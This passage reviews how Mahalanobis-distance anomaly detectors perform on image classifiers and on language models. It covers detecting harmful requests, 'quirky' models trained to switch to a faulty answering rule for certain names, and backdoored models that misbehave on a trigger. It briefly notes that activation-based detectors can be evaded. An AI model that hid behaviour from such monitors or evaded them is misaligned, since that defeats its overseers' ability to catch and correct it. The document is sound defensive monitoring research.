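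## Which variants hold up on near-distribution anomalies in image and text classifiers?

The network's training often matters more than the choice of variant. The relative distance helps most when the network has not been fine-tuned on the normal classes, where it usually detects both near- and far-distribution anomalies much better than the plain tied distance. Fine-tuning removes most of this advantage and sometimes reverses it. Dividing activations by their length lowers the average error about as much as using the relative distance, but the relative distance does slightly better on one carefully checked set of near-distribution photographs.

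### The benchmarks of 2021

Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance on four near-distribution tasks, always with activations from the penultimate layer. The first task treats CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as anomalous, and the second swaps them. The third uses 250-letter stretches of bacterial DNA, with ten classes of bacteria as normal and 60 others as anomalies. The fourth uses chatbot requests from CLINC150, and the anomalies are requests that fit none of its 150 classes.

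For networks trained from scratch, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, from 88.5% to 89.7% with CIFAR-10, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on DNA. The largest softmax probability, which doesn't require fitting Gaussians, scored 80.1%, 89.3% and 66.5% on the same tasks. On all three, the subtraction lifted the Mahalanobis distance from below this simple baseline to slightly above it.

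The gains were larger for most of the pretrained networks. In the table, BiT is a ResNet pretrained on a large image collection, and BERT is a language model. For the DNA task, Ren and colleagues pretrained a BERT-style model on DNA sequences instead of text.

| Network | Normal data | Anomalies | Not fine-tuned, plain → relative (AUROC, %) | Fine-tuned, plain → relative (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
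| ViT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.2 → 79.9 | 94.4 → 93.1 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.9 → 89.7 | 99.9 → 98.8 |
| BiT | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.4 → 84.6 | – |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 → 89.9 | 94.6 → 94.9 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.4 → 81.8 | – |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.6 → 91.2 | – |
| BERT | DNA, ten classes | DNA, other classes | 48.5 → 60.4 | 55.9 → 72.0 |
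| BERT | Chatbot requests | Requests of other kinds | 75.5 → 92.0 | 97.9 → 97.6 |

(The empty BiT cell is deliberate. For that task the paper prints exactly the same two figures with and without fine-tuning, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

Without fine-tuning, the relative distance was better in all eight rows. After fine-tuning, it was slightly worse in three of the five rows with usable figures. The difference on chatbot requests is too small to mean much, since the results have no error bars. For the ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, though, the relative distance raised the share of pairs in which the anomaly looks more normal than the normal picture from 0.13% to 1.18%.

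Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning deletes the features that do not distinguish between classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to remove. This would also explain why fine-tuning improved the plain distance so much. On the first task in the table, the plain distance gained 27 points, more than twice the gain from using the relative distance on the pretrained network.

For text, both distances worked well with a fine-tuned intent classifier, but with BERT, a general language model, used without fine-tuning, the plain distance missed many unfamiliar requests that the relative distance caught. These results come from one dataset and one model from 2021.

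### The plain distance can get worse as training continues

DNA was the exception to the pattern, because the relative distance kept a 16-point lead after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues noticed that the plain distance had been better earlier in training. They followed the small convolutional network that they trained from scratch:

| Training step | Accuracy on training data (%) | Accuracy on test data (%) | Plain distance, AUROC (%) |
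|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 88.59 | 82.20 | 66.19 |
| 500,000 | 99.96 | 85.71 | 53.10 |

As the classifier improved, the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell almost to chance. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with the accuracy and then levelled off. When BERT was fine-tuned, the plain distance's AUROC also declined, from a peak of 77.49%, when the model classified 83.97% of test sequences correctly, to 55.87% at the end.

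That peak is higher than the 72.04% the relative distance reached at the end of fine-tuning. An engineer could stop fine-tuning early and use the plain distance, but would need examples of anomalies to know when to stop, and the classifier would be less accurate.

One possible cause, which Ren and colleagues do not examine, is that the network had nearly memorised its training data. Its training activations would then cluster more tightly around their class means than activations for new normal sequences. A covariance fitted to the training activations would be too narrow for new normal inputs, which would score almost as high as anomalies. The relative distance would avoid some of this inflation, because excess spread cancels in any direction where the class means coincide. This is easy to check on another network by comparing the scores of training and held-out normal inputs. If they differ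 widely, fitting the covariance to held-out data should help.

### ImageNet classifiers on the same anomalies

Results from different papers are hard to compare if the papers use different anomalies. OpenOOD v1.5 is a shared benchmark with fixed test sets. For ImageNet, it has two near-distribution sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard, and three far-distribution sets: iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

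Two studies from 2026 report results on all five sets. Janiak and colleagues compare the plain and relative distances on 22 vision transformers. *MahaVar* uses three networks to compare the plain distance, the length-normalised distance and its own method, which adds a term for the spread of an input's distances across classes. The table gives FPR95, so lower is better. The figures for groups of models and all the far-distribution figures are averages of the published results.

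| Study | Models | Variant | NINCO (%) | SSB-Hard (%) | Far average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues, 2026 | 17 fine-tuned on ImageNet | Plain | 44.3 | 76.1 | 24.6 |
| | | Relative | 42.1 | 78.1 | 23.7 |
| | 5 not fine-tuned on ImageNet | Plain | 57.4 | 80.1 | 34.3 |
| | | Relative | 45.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |
| *MahaVar*, 2026 | ResNet-50 | Plain | 94.8 | 97.5 | 75.7 |
| | | Normalised | 67.4 | 86.2 | 24.0 |
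| | | Normalised, with spread | 63.9 | 83.6 | 19.6 |
| | Swin-B | Plain | 68.7 | 81.9 | 43.6 |
| | | Normalised | 60.2 | 74.5 | 35.6 |
| | | Normalised, with spread | 55.2 | 70.3 | 32.3 |
| | ViT-B | Plain | 57.8 | 75.7 | 36.2 |
| | | Normalised | 58.3 | 74.7 | 37.2 |
| | | Normalised, with spread | 58.0 | 73.8 | 36.8 |

Janiak and colleagues confirmed the effect of fine-tuning on a much larger scale. On NINCO, the relative distance lowered the FPR95 by 12 points for the models without ImageNet fine-tuning and by 2 points for the others.

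Two pairs of models show the effect most cleanly, because each pair is the same network, first trained to classify ImageNet-21k, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. For a ViT, the relative distance lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 64.1% to 45.1% before fine-tuning but raised it from 40.5% to 42.5% afterward. For EVA02, another transformer, it lowered the FPR95 from 63.8% to 39.3% before fine-tuning and barely changed it afterward, from 42.4% to 42.5%. So a network that has not been fine-tuned can come close to one that has, or even overtake it, if the detector subtracts the background. This helps anyone who wants to fit a detector to a general-purpose model but cannot afford to retrain it.

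Models without ImageNet fine-tuning also gain from the relative distance on far anomalies. Their far average fell by almost 12 points, as much as their NINCO figure. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative distance to improve detection of near-distribution anomalies and tested it only on those, but for these models it corrects a more general weakness of the plain distance.

### Where the relative distance loses

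On SSB-Hard, which is also a near-distribution set, the relative distance did worse than the plain one for 17 of the 22 models. The losses were mostly a few points, and neither distance detected these anomalies well. For the 17 models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the loss on SSB-Hard was almost exactly as large as the gain on NINCO. Knowing that anomalies are near-distribution is therefore not enough to choose between the two distances.

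A possible reason is that the relative distance can accept inputs far beyond a class mean in directions where the known classes overlap. Such directions should be common in ImageNet because it has many closely related classes, such as dog breeds. But no one has tested whether the anomalies in SSB-Hard deviate in these directions.

On far-distribution anomalies, the relative distance's clearest losses were on Textures, where it did worse for 10 of the 22 models. The FPR95 of a large ViT rose from 20.5% to 29.9%, and that of a base-sized ViT from 31.9% to 39.3%. This fits what Chen, Lin and colleagues found on a ResNet-50, where the directions in which the class means coincide detected textures better than the directions that separate the classes. The subtraction gives little weight to directions in which the class means are close together, even when it discards none completely.

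DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, did worse with the relative distance than with the plain distance on all five sets. Its FPR95 rose from 42.4% to 57.7% on NINCO and from 30.2% to 41.5% on Textures. DINOv2 was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the relative distance does not always help models without that fine-tuning. The other four such models improved by 13 to 25 points on NINCO, but they had done worse than DINOv2 with the plain distance.

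### Subtract the background, or normalise the length?

Janiak and colleagues also tried each correction alone and both together on 21 of their 22 models. The table gives the average FPR95 on NINCO and on all five sets.

| Variant | NINCO (%) | All five sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Normalised | 45.0 | 37.6 |
| Relative | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| Normalised and relative | 42.1 | 37.5 |

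Over all five sets, normalising alone does slightly better than subtracting alone, and doing both adds almost nothing. On NINCO the subtraction matters more. There, the normalised relative distance was better than the normalised ordinary distance for 16 of the 21 models, but averaged over the other four sets it was worse by about half a point.

All four variants beat the simpler detectors on NINCO, where the largest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 55.8% and a nearest-neighbour score had 49.3%. In 2021 the relative distance was barely ahead of the softmax probability for networks trained from scratch, but it leads by 13 points for these pretrained transformers.

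Across Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, the normalised distance did four points better on average than the normalised relative distance. But their collection included ResNets, some of which did worse when the relative distance was normalised, whereas Janiak and colleagues tested only transformers. Averages depend on which models are included, so a difference of a point or two between these variants can easily change sign with a different selection.

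### Using the distances to the other classes

The plain distance keeps only the distance to the nearest class and ignores the rest. The method of *MahaVar* also uses how much the distances differ from one another. In the convention where higher means more anomalous, its score is

minₖ Dₖ²(z) − α · Varₖ[Dₖ²(z)],

where Dₖ² is the squared distance to class k with a tied covariance, Varₖ is the variance over the classes, and z has first been divided by its length.

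A normal input should lie close to the mean of its own class and far from all the others, which makes the variance of its distances large. An anomaly that belongs to no class tends to have more similar distances to the class means. Suppose there are ten classes, and a normal input has a squared distance of 500 to its own class mean and 900 to each of the others. The variance is then 0.09 × 400² = 14,400. If an anomaly also has a squared distance of 500 to the nearest mean, but 600 to each of the others, its variance is 0.09 × 100² = 900. The plain score is 500 for both. With α = 0.01, the new score is 500 − 144 = 356 for the normal input and 500 − 9 = 491 for the anomaly.

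Expanding the distance shows where this extra information comes from:

Dₖ² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The first term is the same for every class, so it drops out of the variance. The variance then depends on the activation only through the directions that separate the class means, of which there are at most K − 1. The relative distance keeps these same directions. But the new score also includes the full distance to the nearest class, so a deviation in any other direction still affects the score. It therefore discards less than the relative distance does, but it also keeps the noise from those other directions.

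The theoretical argument relies on neural collapse, a pattern seen late in classifier training. The activations of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means become equally far from the overall mean and from each other. *MahaVar* proves that if this holds approximately for normal inputs, their variance is higher than that of any anomaly whose direction differs enough from that of every class mean. The proof uses Euclidean distance for simplicity. The condition on direction is least likely to hold for near-distribution anomalies, since the activations for a picture of an unseen dog breed will probably point towards the mean of a known breed.

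Neural collapse in this form also needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. ViT-B has only 768 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its average AUROC rose by just 0.3 points over the normalised distance, compared with 1.2 points for each of the other two networks.

Near-distribution anomalies benefited about as much as far-distribution ones. The average FPR95 over the three networks fell from 70.2% to 67.5% on the two near sets and from 32.2% to 29.6% on the three far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the average AUROC over near and far sets was 66.9% for the plain distance, 82.8% after normalising and 83.8% with the spread term. The baseline, the largest softmax probability, scored 78.7%, well above the plain distance but below the other two.

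The spread works only as a supplement, since it had an average AUROC of 59.9% when used alone on ImageNet. The weight α also needs tuning, and *MahaVar* tuned it on anomalous images, which came from a validation split of OpenImage-O for the ImageNet experiments. The plain and normalised distances were not tuned on anomalous images. A ratio-based version without α did slightly better than the tuned one on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0% against 41.3%, so tuning probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

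### A broader comparison of scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores, including the plain and normalised Mahalanobis distances but not the relative distance. They used CLIP to sort sets of anomalies into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the normal data. For each group, they identified the leading scores whose results did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

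For convolutional networks trained on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, the largest logit (the classifier's raw score for a class, before the softmax) and the energy score, a smooth version of that maximum, consistently performed best on near-distribution anomalies. For fine-tuned ViTs, no family of scores dominated, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance was among the best for some datasets. The plain Mahalanobis distance was competitive mainly when convolutional networks trained with an option to abstain were tested on far-distribution anomalies.

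Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also projected the activations onto the highest-variance directions before scoring them. This improved the plain distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but did not bring it into the leading group. Bolluyt and Comaniciu likewise found an improvement when they dropped the lowest-variance directions. For detecting near-distribution anomalies on these convolutional networks, using the logits might work better than any of the Mahalanobis variants that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested.

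Their figures cannot go into the table above because they measured performance mainly with AUGRC, which averages the risk of accepting an anomaly over all thresholds, and compared anomalies only with normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly. People also use "near" and "far" loosely. House numbers are the standard example of a far-distribution anomaly for CIFAR-10, but their grouping puts them in the middle group for CIFAR-10 and in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

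### Which comparisons are fair?

The fairest comparisons use the same activations and anomalies and change only the score. Most comparisons within each study above do this, but comparisons between studies do not, mainly because the networks were trained differently. On NINCO, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 40.5% with the fine-tuned ViT of Janiak and colleagues and 57.8% with the ViT-B in *MahaVar*, although both are base-sized vision transformers. With the *MahaVar* network, the three variants differ by less than one point, so the choice of network made far more difference than the choice of score.

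The number of classes also changes what the relative distance does. With the ten classes of the DNA task, it uses only nine directions, whereas on ImageNet it may use every direction and change only the weights. The 2021 and 2026 tests therefore share a formula but test quite different operations, and a large gain in one is weak evidence for a gain in the other. The choice of layer is a smaller concern here, because these studies all took activations from just before the classifier's final scores.

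*MahaVar* adds a ridge of 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance, for both plain and normalised activations. Normalised activations have unit length, so their total variance is at most 1, and their average variance across the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 is at most 0.0005. The ridge is at least twice that average, which is equivalent to shrinkage with α of 0.67 or more. Plain activations are usually much longer, so the same ridge affects them less.

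The "normalised" rows for ResNet-50 therefore combine normalising with heavy shrinkage, which makes the detector closer to a Euclidean distance than the formula suggests. Consistent with this, *MahaVar* reports that replacing the normalised Mahalanobis distance with a Euclidean one lowered the average AUROC over the three networks only from 87.75% to 87.39%. Part of the large improvement over the plain distance on ResNet-50 may come from the shrinkage, and a fair test would tune it separately for each variant.

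## Which variants work on language-model activations when the anomaly lies in behaviour?

No variant has worked reliably. Among variants that use only trusted data, the plain distance has done best on average, but its results range from perfect on arithmetic to chance or worse on other tasks. A variant that also uses unlabelled test data did better. Subtracting a diagonal background distance, which researchers proposed for detecting harmful requests, did worse than the plain distance in two later studies.

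### What is the detector looking for?

The detectors discussed so far look for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano introduced in 2022, aims to flag inputs that the model answers using a different internal process than it uses on trusted data, even when the question and answer both look ordinary. For example, a model might normally work out the right answer but switch to a crude rule of thumb for certain users.

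The trusted data are usually questions that people can check, but the detector has to work on harder questions that they can't. It has no examples of the anomaly to learn from, and usually no classes. When there are no classes, the class-specific, tied and marginal distances are the same, so the usual relative distance is always zero. The remaining options are to regularise the covariance, drop some directions, ignore correlations, or use a different background distribution for the relative distance. Below, "plain distance" means the distance under one Gaussian fitted to the trusted data.

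### Harmful requests as anomalies

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, contains an early test on language models. The normal data were conversations in which people asked for help with ordinary text-based tasks. The anomalies were conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The data had no natural classes, so the researchers used the simplified relative distance, whose background has a diagonal covariance, Σ_diag:

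score(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (z − μ).

Detection improved with model size and was best in the middle layers. The highest AUROC, about 85%, came from a 52-billion-parameter model.

A few examples of the anomaly improved detection much more than a larger model did. With ten harmful requests to learn from, the largest model's AUROC rose to 94%. A model with 13 million parameters reached 86% with ten examples, slightly more than the largest model, 4,000 times its size, reached with none.

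Harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in what they ask for, so detecting them is still detecting unusual inputs. It doesn't show that the distance can detect a change in how a model arrives at its answers.

### Models that answer differently for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which the process does change. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition questions, the model given Bob's name learns to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, known as natural language inference (NLI), its answer under Bob's rule depends only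 on whether words such as "not" and "never" appear.

Their detector doesn't use the raw activations.

1. For each layer, train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activation whether Alice would call the statement true. Use only easy questions with Alice in the prompt.
2. Collect the outputs of all the probes into one vector per question.
3. Fit a single Gaussian to these vectors for Alice's easy questions.
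4. Score hard questions by their Mahalanobis distance, and measure how well the score separates Bob's from Alice's.

The vector has one number per layer, so for Mistral 7B it has 32 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for a raw activation. Its covariance matrix is therefore much easier to estimate.

The average AUROC was between 90% and 95%, depending on how Mallen and colleagues trained the probes. Detection was nearly perfect on most datasets where the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently. The table gives the results for probes trained with labels. A contrast pair is the same question followed by each of the two possible answers. In an appendix, they also subtracted the diagonal, which lowered the average AUROC for every type of probe.

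| Probe | All datasets, plain → diagonal subtracted (AUROC, %) | NLI only, plain → diagonal subtracted (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 → 90 | 99 → 71 |
| Difference between class means | 93 → 91 | 98 → 84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 95 → 89 | 99 → 71 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 95 → 89 | 98 → 68 |
| Difference between means on contrast pairs | 92 → 88 | 97 → 74 |

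Much of the damage came from NLI. For logistic regression, that one dataset accounts for about 60% of the total loss over 11 datasets.

Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob, so the plain distance could have scored highly just by detecting the unfamiliar name, without detecting any change in the model's process.

### A harder test with many names

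Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to close this loophole by replacing Alice with 16 names that call for correct answers and Bob with 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted data were the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data were the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test data was new, so a new name was no longer a sign of an anomaly. With Mistral 7B and the plain distance on raw activations, detection got worse, often by a large margin, or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113).

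The plain distance had an average AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral 7B and 74.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, but results varied greatly between datasets. The table combines Johnston and colleagues' results with a progress update by EleutherAI, the research group behind both quirky-model papers. All figures combine scores from several layers. The "top directions" column uses only the highest-variance eigendirections, and the "whitening-based" columns use a score, explained below, that also needs unlabelled test data.

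| Dataset | Mistral, plain (AUROC, %) | Mistral, top directions (AUROC, %) | Mistral, whitening-based (AUROC, %) | Llama, plain (AUROC, %) | Llama, whitening-based (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subtraction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Multiplication | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
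| Squaring | – | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 98.8 | 75.4 | 100.0 | 51.7 | 62.2 |
| Population of a city | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| NLI | 56.8 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| Sentiment of a review | 68.7 | 76.0 | 97.5 | 54.1 | 78.9 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 59.5 | 36.7 | 63.7 | 36.5 | 38.6 |

The plain Mistral column averages 87.1%, but Johnston and colleagues later published 81.6%. For individual datasets, their paper reports this detector's results only for single layers and as averages over layers, so the difference may come from how they combined the layers.

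Dropping the low-variance directions helped on NLI and sentiment but hurt on five of the other seven datasets, most on the hemisphere questions. The average over the nine datasets fell from 87.1% to 82.8%. So, as with image anomalies, these directions carried useful signal for some faulty rules and mostly noise for others.

Almost every method did poorly on sentiment. The mean AUROC across all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried was 48.8% on Mistral and 52.8% on Llama, even though both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

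### What do the scores really measure?

The averages make the gap between the two models look larger than it is. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups on the hard NLI, SciQ and hemisphere questions, so a detector had little to find there. The plain distance averages 74.1% on Llama with these three tasks included and 85.7% without them. It still fails on population and sentiment, where Llama's behaviour did change.

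Mistral's result on modular addition raises the opposite problem, because the plain distance separated the two groups perfectly even though Mistral had not learned the faulty rule. The distance can't have detected a change in how the model answers, so it probably detected the type of name. Fine-tuning on 32 names in two groups could lead a model to represent the group even where this doesn't affect its answers. This could also explain some of the perfect scores on other arithmetic datasets.

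On Mistral, the plain distance also worked about as well on questions where the correct answer and the faulty rule agree (82.8%) as on those where they disagree (79.0%). A method that detects differences in process should give this result, since the process can differ even if the answers match, but so should one that detects differences in names.

On SciQ, the detectors seem to have responded to the answer itself. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". When the faulty rule disagrees with the truth on a hard question, it nearly always answers "true", which is common in the trusted data, while a normal input gives the answer "false", which is rare there. On these questions, the distance along Mistral's top directions had an AUROC of 19.5%, so it usually ranked the normal input as more anomalous. An engineer can avoid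 this failure by balancing the answers in the trusted data, but hard questions could differ from easy ones in other ways that nobody has thought to balance.

### Using unlabelled test data

The best results in the table come from quantum entropy, a score that Johnston and colleagues adapted from a method for finding corrupted training data. It requires a batch of test inputs, but the anomalous ones don't have to be labelled.

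1. Fit the mean and covariance to the trusted activations.
2. Whiten the test activations with them.
3. Compute the covariance of the whitened test activations. A variance well above 1 means that the test data vary more in that direction than the trusted data did.
4. Score each test input by a compromise between its full Mahalanobis distance and its distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

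This helps because you can't tell from trusted data alone which directions matter. Suppose an anomaly shifts an activation by 5 standard deviations along one of 1,000 whitened directions. This adds 25 to the squared distance, which has a standard deviation of about 45 across normal inputs, so the plain distance has an AUROC of only about 65%. If half of the test inputs are anomalies, the variance of the test inputs in that direction is about 7 instead of 1, so the direction is easy to find, and the distance along it alone separates anomalies from normal inputs almost perfectly.

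The average AUROC was 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. Excluding the three datasets where the behaviour had not changed raises the Llama average to 90.4%. The largest gains were on sentiment, with 29 points on Mistral and 25 on Llama.

The advantage depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. If only 1% of the inputs in the example were anomalous, the variance in the important direction would be about 1.25, which is easy to confuse with sampling noise. A harmless difference between trusted and test data, such as harder questions, also creates excess variance and could make the score emphasise the wrong direction. Quantum entropy therefore suits reviewing a collection of past outputs better than catching an anomaly the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues call these two settings "offline" and "online".

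A relative distance with the test data as its background compares each input's density under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with its density under one fitted to the test data. On Mistral this averaged 82.8%, barely better than the plain distance. It requires estimating a second full covariance matrix, and the datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions, so estimation error may have cancelled most of the benefit. Quantum entropy relies more on the few directions with the most excess variance, which are easier to estimate.

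Regularisation is also important for the plain distance because the datasets are small. Shrinkage greatly improved detection in chatbot classifiers with few examples, but neither quirky-model paper compares different amounts of shrinkage.

### Why did subtracting the diagonal distance hurt?

According to Mallen and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found that the simplified relative distance improved detection, but Mallen and colleagues found it slightly worse on probe outputs. In preliminary experiments on their own models, Johnston and colleagues found that a version of it performed poorly compared with the plain distance and dropped it, but they give no figures. The two later results are not fully independent, because the papers share an author and a family of datasets.

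Neither paper explains the result, but the formula suggests a reason. Let cᵢ be the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For Gaussian normal data, the variance of the score is

2 ∑ᵢ (1 − cᵢ)²,

which equals twice the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of different coordinates, counting each pair in both orders. The variance of the plain distance is 2d. The subtraction therefore makes normal scores more variable whenever the typical correlation, measured as a root mean square, is above 1/√(d − 1). That threshold is 0.18 for 32 probe outputs and only 0.016 for 4,096 activation coordinates.

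Probe outputs should correlate strongly, because all the probes try to predict the same answer. If there are 32 probes and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the direction in which all the outputs rise or fall together has an eigenvalue of 25.8, and the other 31 directions have eigenvalues of 0.2. Consider an anomaly that deviates only in those 31 low-variance directions and adds 40 to the plain distance. The plain distance would detect it with an AUROC of about 99%. The subtraction reduces the anomaly's contribution to 32 and adds a large random term from the high-variance direction, which lowers the AUROC to about 82%.

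The relative distance is even worse at detecting anomalies that deviate in the wide direction. If every probe output is one standard deviation higher than usual, the plain distance rises by about 1, but the simplified relative distance falls by about 31, so the input looks much more normal. Some quirky behaviour does show up in wide directions. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations for the population questions, the largest principal component in a middle layer clearly separates the two groups of names.

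The subtraction could still help on other data. Some inputs deviate more than others in every direction, much as image activations vary in length. If the squared size of the deviation varies by 10% between inputs, that alone gives the plain distance in 4,096 dimensions a standard deviation of about 410, compared with 91 for Gaussian data. The diagonal distance changes by the same proportion, so subtracting it removes most of this variation. This might be why the subtraction helped with harmful requests, where the normal conversations were very diverse. Both explanations are untested conjectures.

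The experiments may not have used the same formula. Mallen and colleagues describe subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, whereas Bai and colleagues subtract one distance from another. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, the input that breaks the correlation scores 18 with Bai and colleagues' formula and −2.2 with Mallen and colleagues' description taken literally. If Mallen and colleagues used the literal version, their test provides little evidence about the simplified relative distance.

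### Would a different kind of detector do better?

The Gaussian model doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a detector that doesn't assume one did only slightly better. Johnston and colleagues tried the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the trusted data are around an input with how sparse they are around its nearest neighbours. It averaged 84.6% on Mistral and 76.2% on Llama, two or three points better than the plain distance.

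The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. The methods therefore tended to do well or badly on the same datasets and layers, though they may have flagged different inputs. Changing the shape of the fitted distribution did little where the plain distance was close to chance.

In a second update, EleutherAI reports the same pattern for two more elaborate methods on Llama. The first, a normalising flow, transforms activations so that they should follow a simple distribution. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 73.7% on the transformed activations and 74.1% on the raw ones, while the flow's own density gave only 58.1%. The second, a sparse autoencoder, describes an activation by a small number of active features chosen from a large set. A Mahalanobis distance on these features with a diagonal covariance averaged 72.9%, and counting the features that had never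 been active in the trusted data averaged 73.7%.

The size of the difference between the two groups of activations predicted detection much better than the choice of method did. EleutherAI measured it as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr Σ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean test activations for the Alice-like and Bob-like names and Σ is the covariance of all the test activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

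These limits are close to what the formula for the plain distance predicts if the difference between the groups is spread over all directions in proportion to their variance. Such a difference adds S × d to the score, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, S = 0.01 adds 41, or about half a standard deviation of the normal scores, which gives an AUROC of about 62%. S = 0.1 adds 410, or 4.5 standard deviations, which gives almost perfect detection. This calculation ignores estimation error and the shift from easy to hard questions. A difference concentrated in low-variance directions would be detectable at a much smaller S. That could explain why EleutherAI found three exceptions (population, addition and subtraction) where detection in single layers of Mistral was fairly good despite a small S.

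An engineer can't compute S in advance, since it requires examples of the anomaly. But the pattern suggests that better covariance estimates won't make detection work if normal and anomalous activations hardly differ. On some datasets, Llama's behaviour was clearly quirky, but no method detected it reliably. EleutherAI found this discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

Measuring something other than activations sometimes helped. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if a particular attention head's output were altered, and any of the detectors can use these estimated effects in place of activations. For NLI on Mistral, the local outlier factor detected the change of process from these effects (AUROC 95.7%) but not from activations (51.3%). On average, however, the effects worked no better than activations. With a Mahalanobis distance they scored 82.7%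 on Mistral and 63.9% on Llama, and combining them with activations did not improve on activations alone.

### Testing which data explain an answer

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether the model's answer depends on the same parameters as its answers on trusted data, and does not use activations.

1. Draw many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters from a distribution around the trained values.
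2. For each copy, record the loss (a measure of error) on every trusted example.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, treating the original model's own answer as the correct one.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, an alteration that damages it should raise both losses together. For small alterations, the covariance between two losses is approximately

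∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction of parameter space, and β and γ are constants. The inverse matrix has the same form as a Mahalanobis distance with a ridge. It gives the most weight to directions in which changing the parameters hardly affects the trusted loss, and γ limits that weight. Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden behaviour should concentrate in these flat directions, because a mechanism that used the others would disturb the model's normal answers and be easier to notice.

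They tested the method mainly on models with backdoors, which behave normally unless a trigger appears in the input. On language models they report AUROCs of at least 98% across several types of backdoor, a significant improvement over their baselines. They count Mahalanobis distances, including the length-normalised version of Müller and Hein, among the existing general-purpose methods. They also argue that any detector based on activations is vulnerable to models or inputs designed to evade it.

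These figures can't be compared directly with those for the quirky models, because a backdoor trigger is often a fixed phrase with a drastic effect, whereas the quirky models switch between two plausible ways of answering the same question. A fair comparison would require running both kinds of detector on the sentiment and population questions with Llama, where the behaviour changes but the plain distance performs close to chance.
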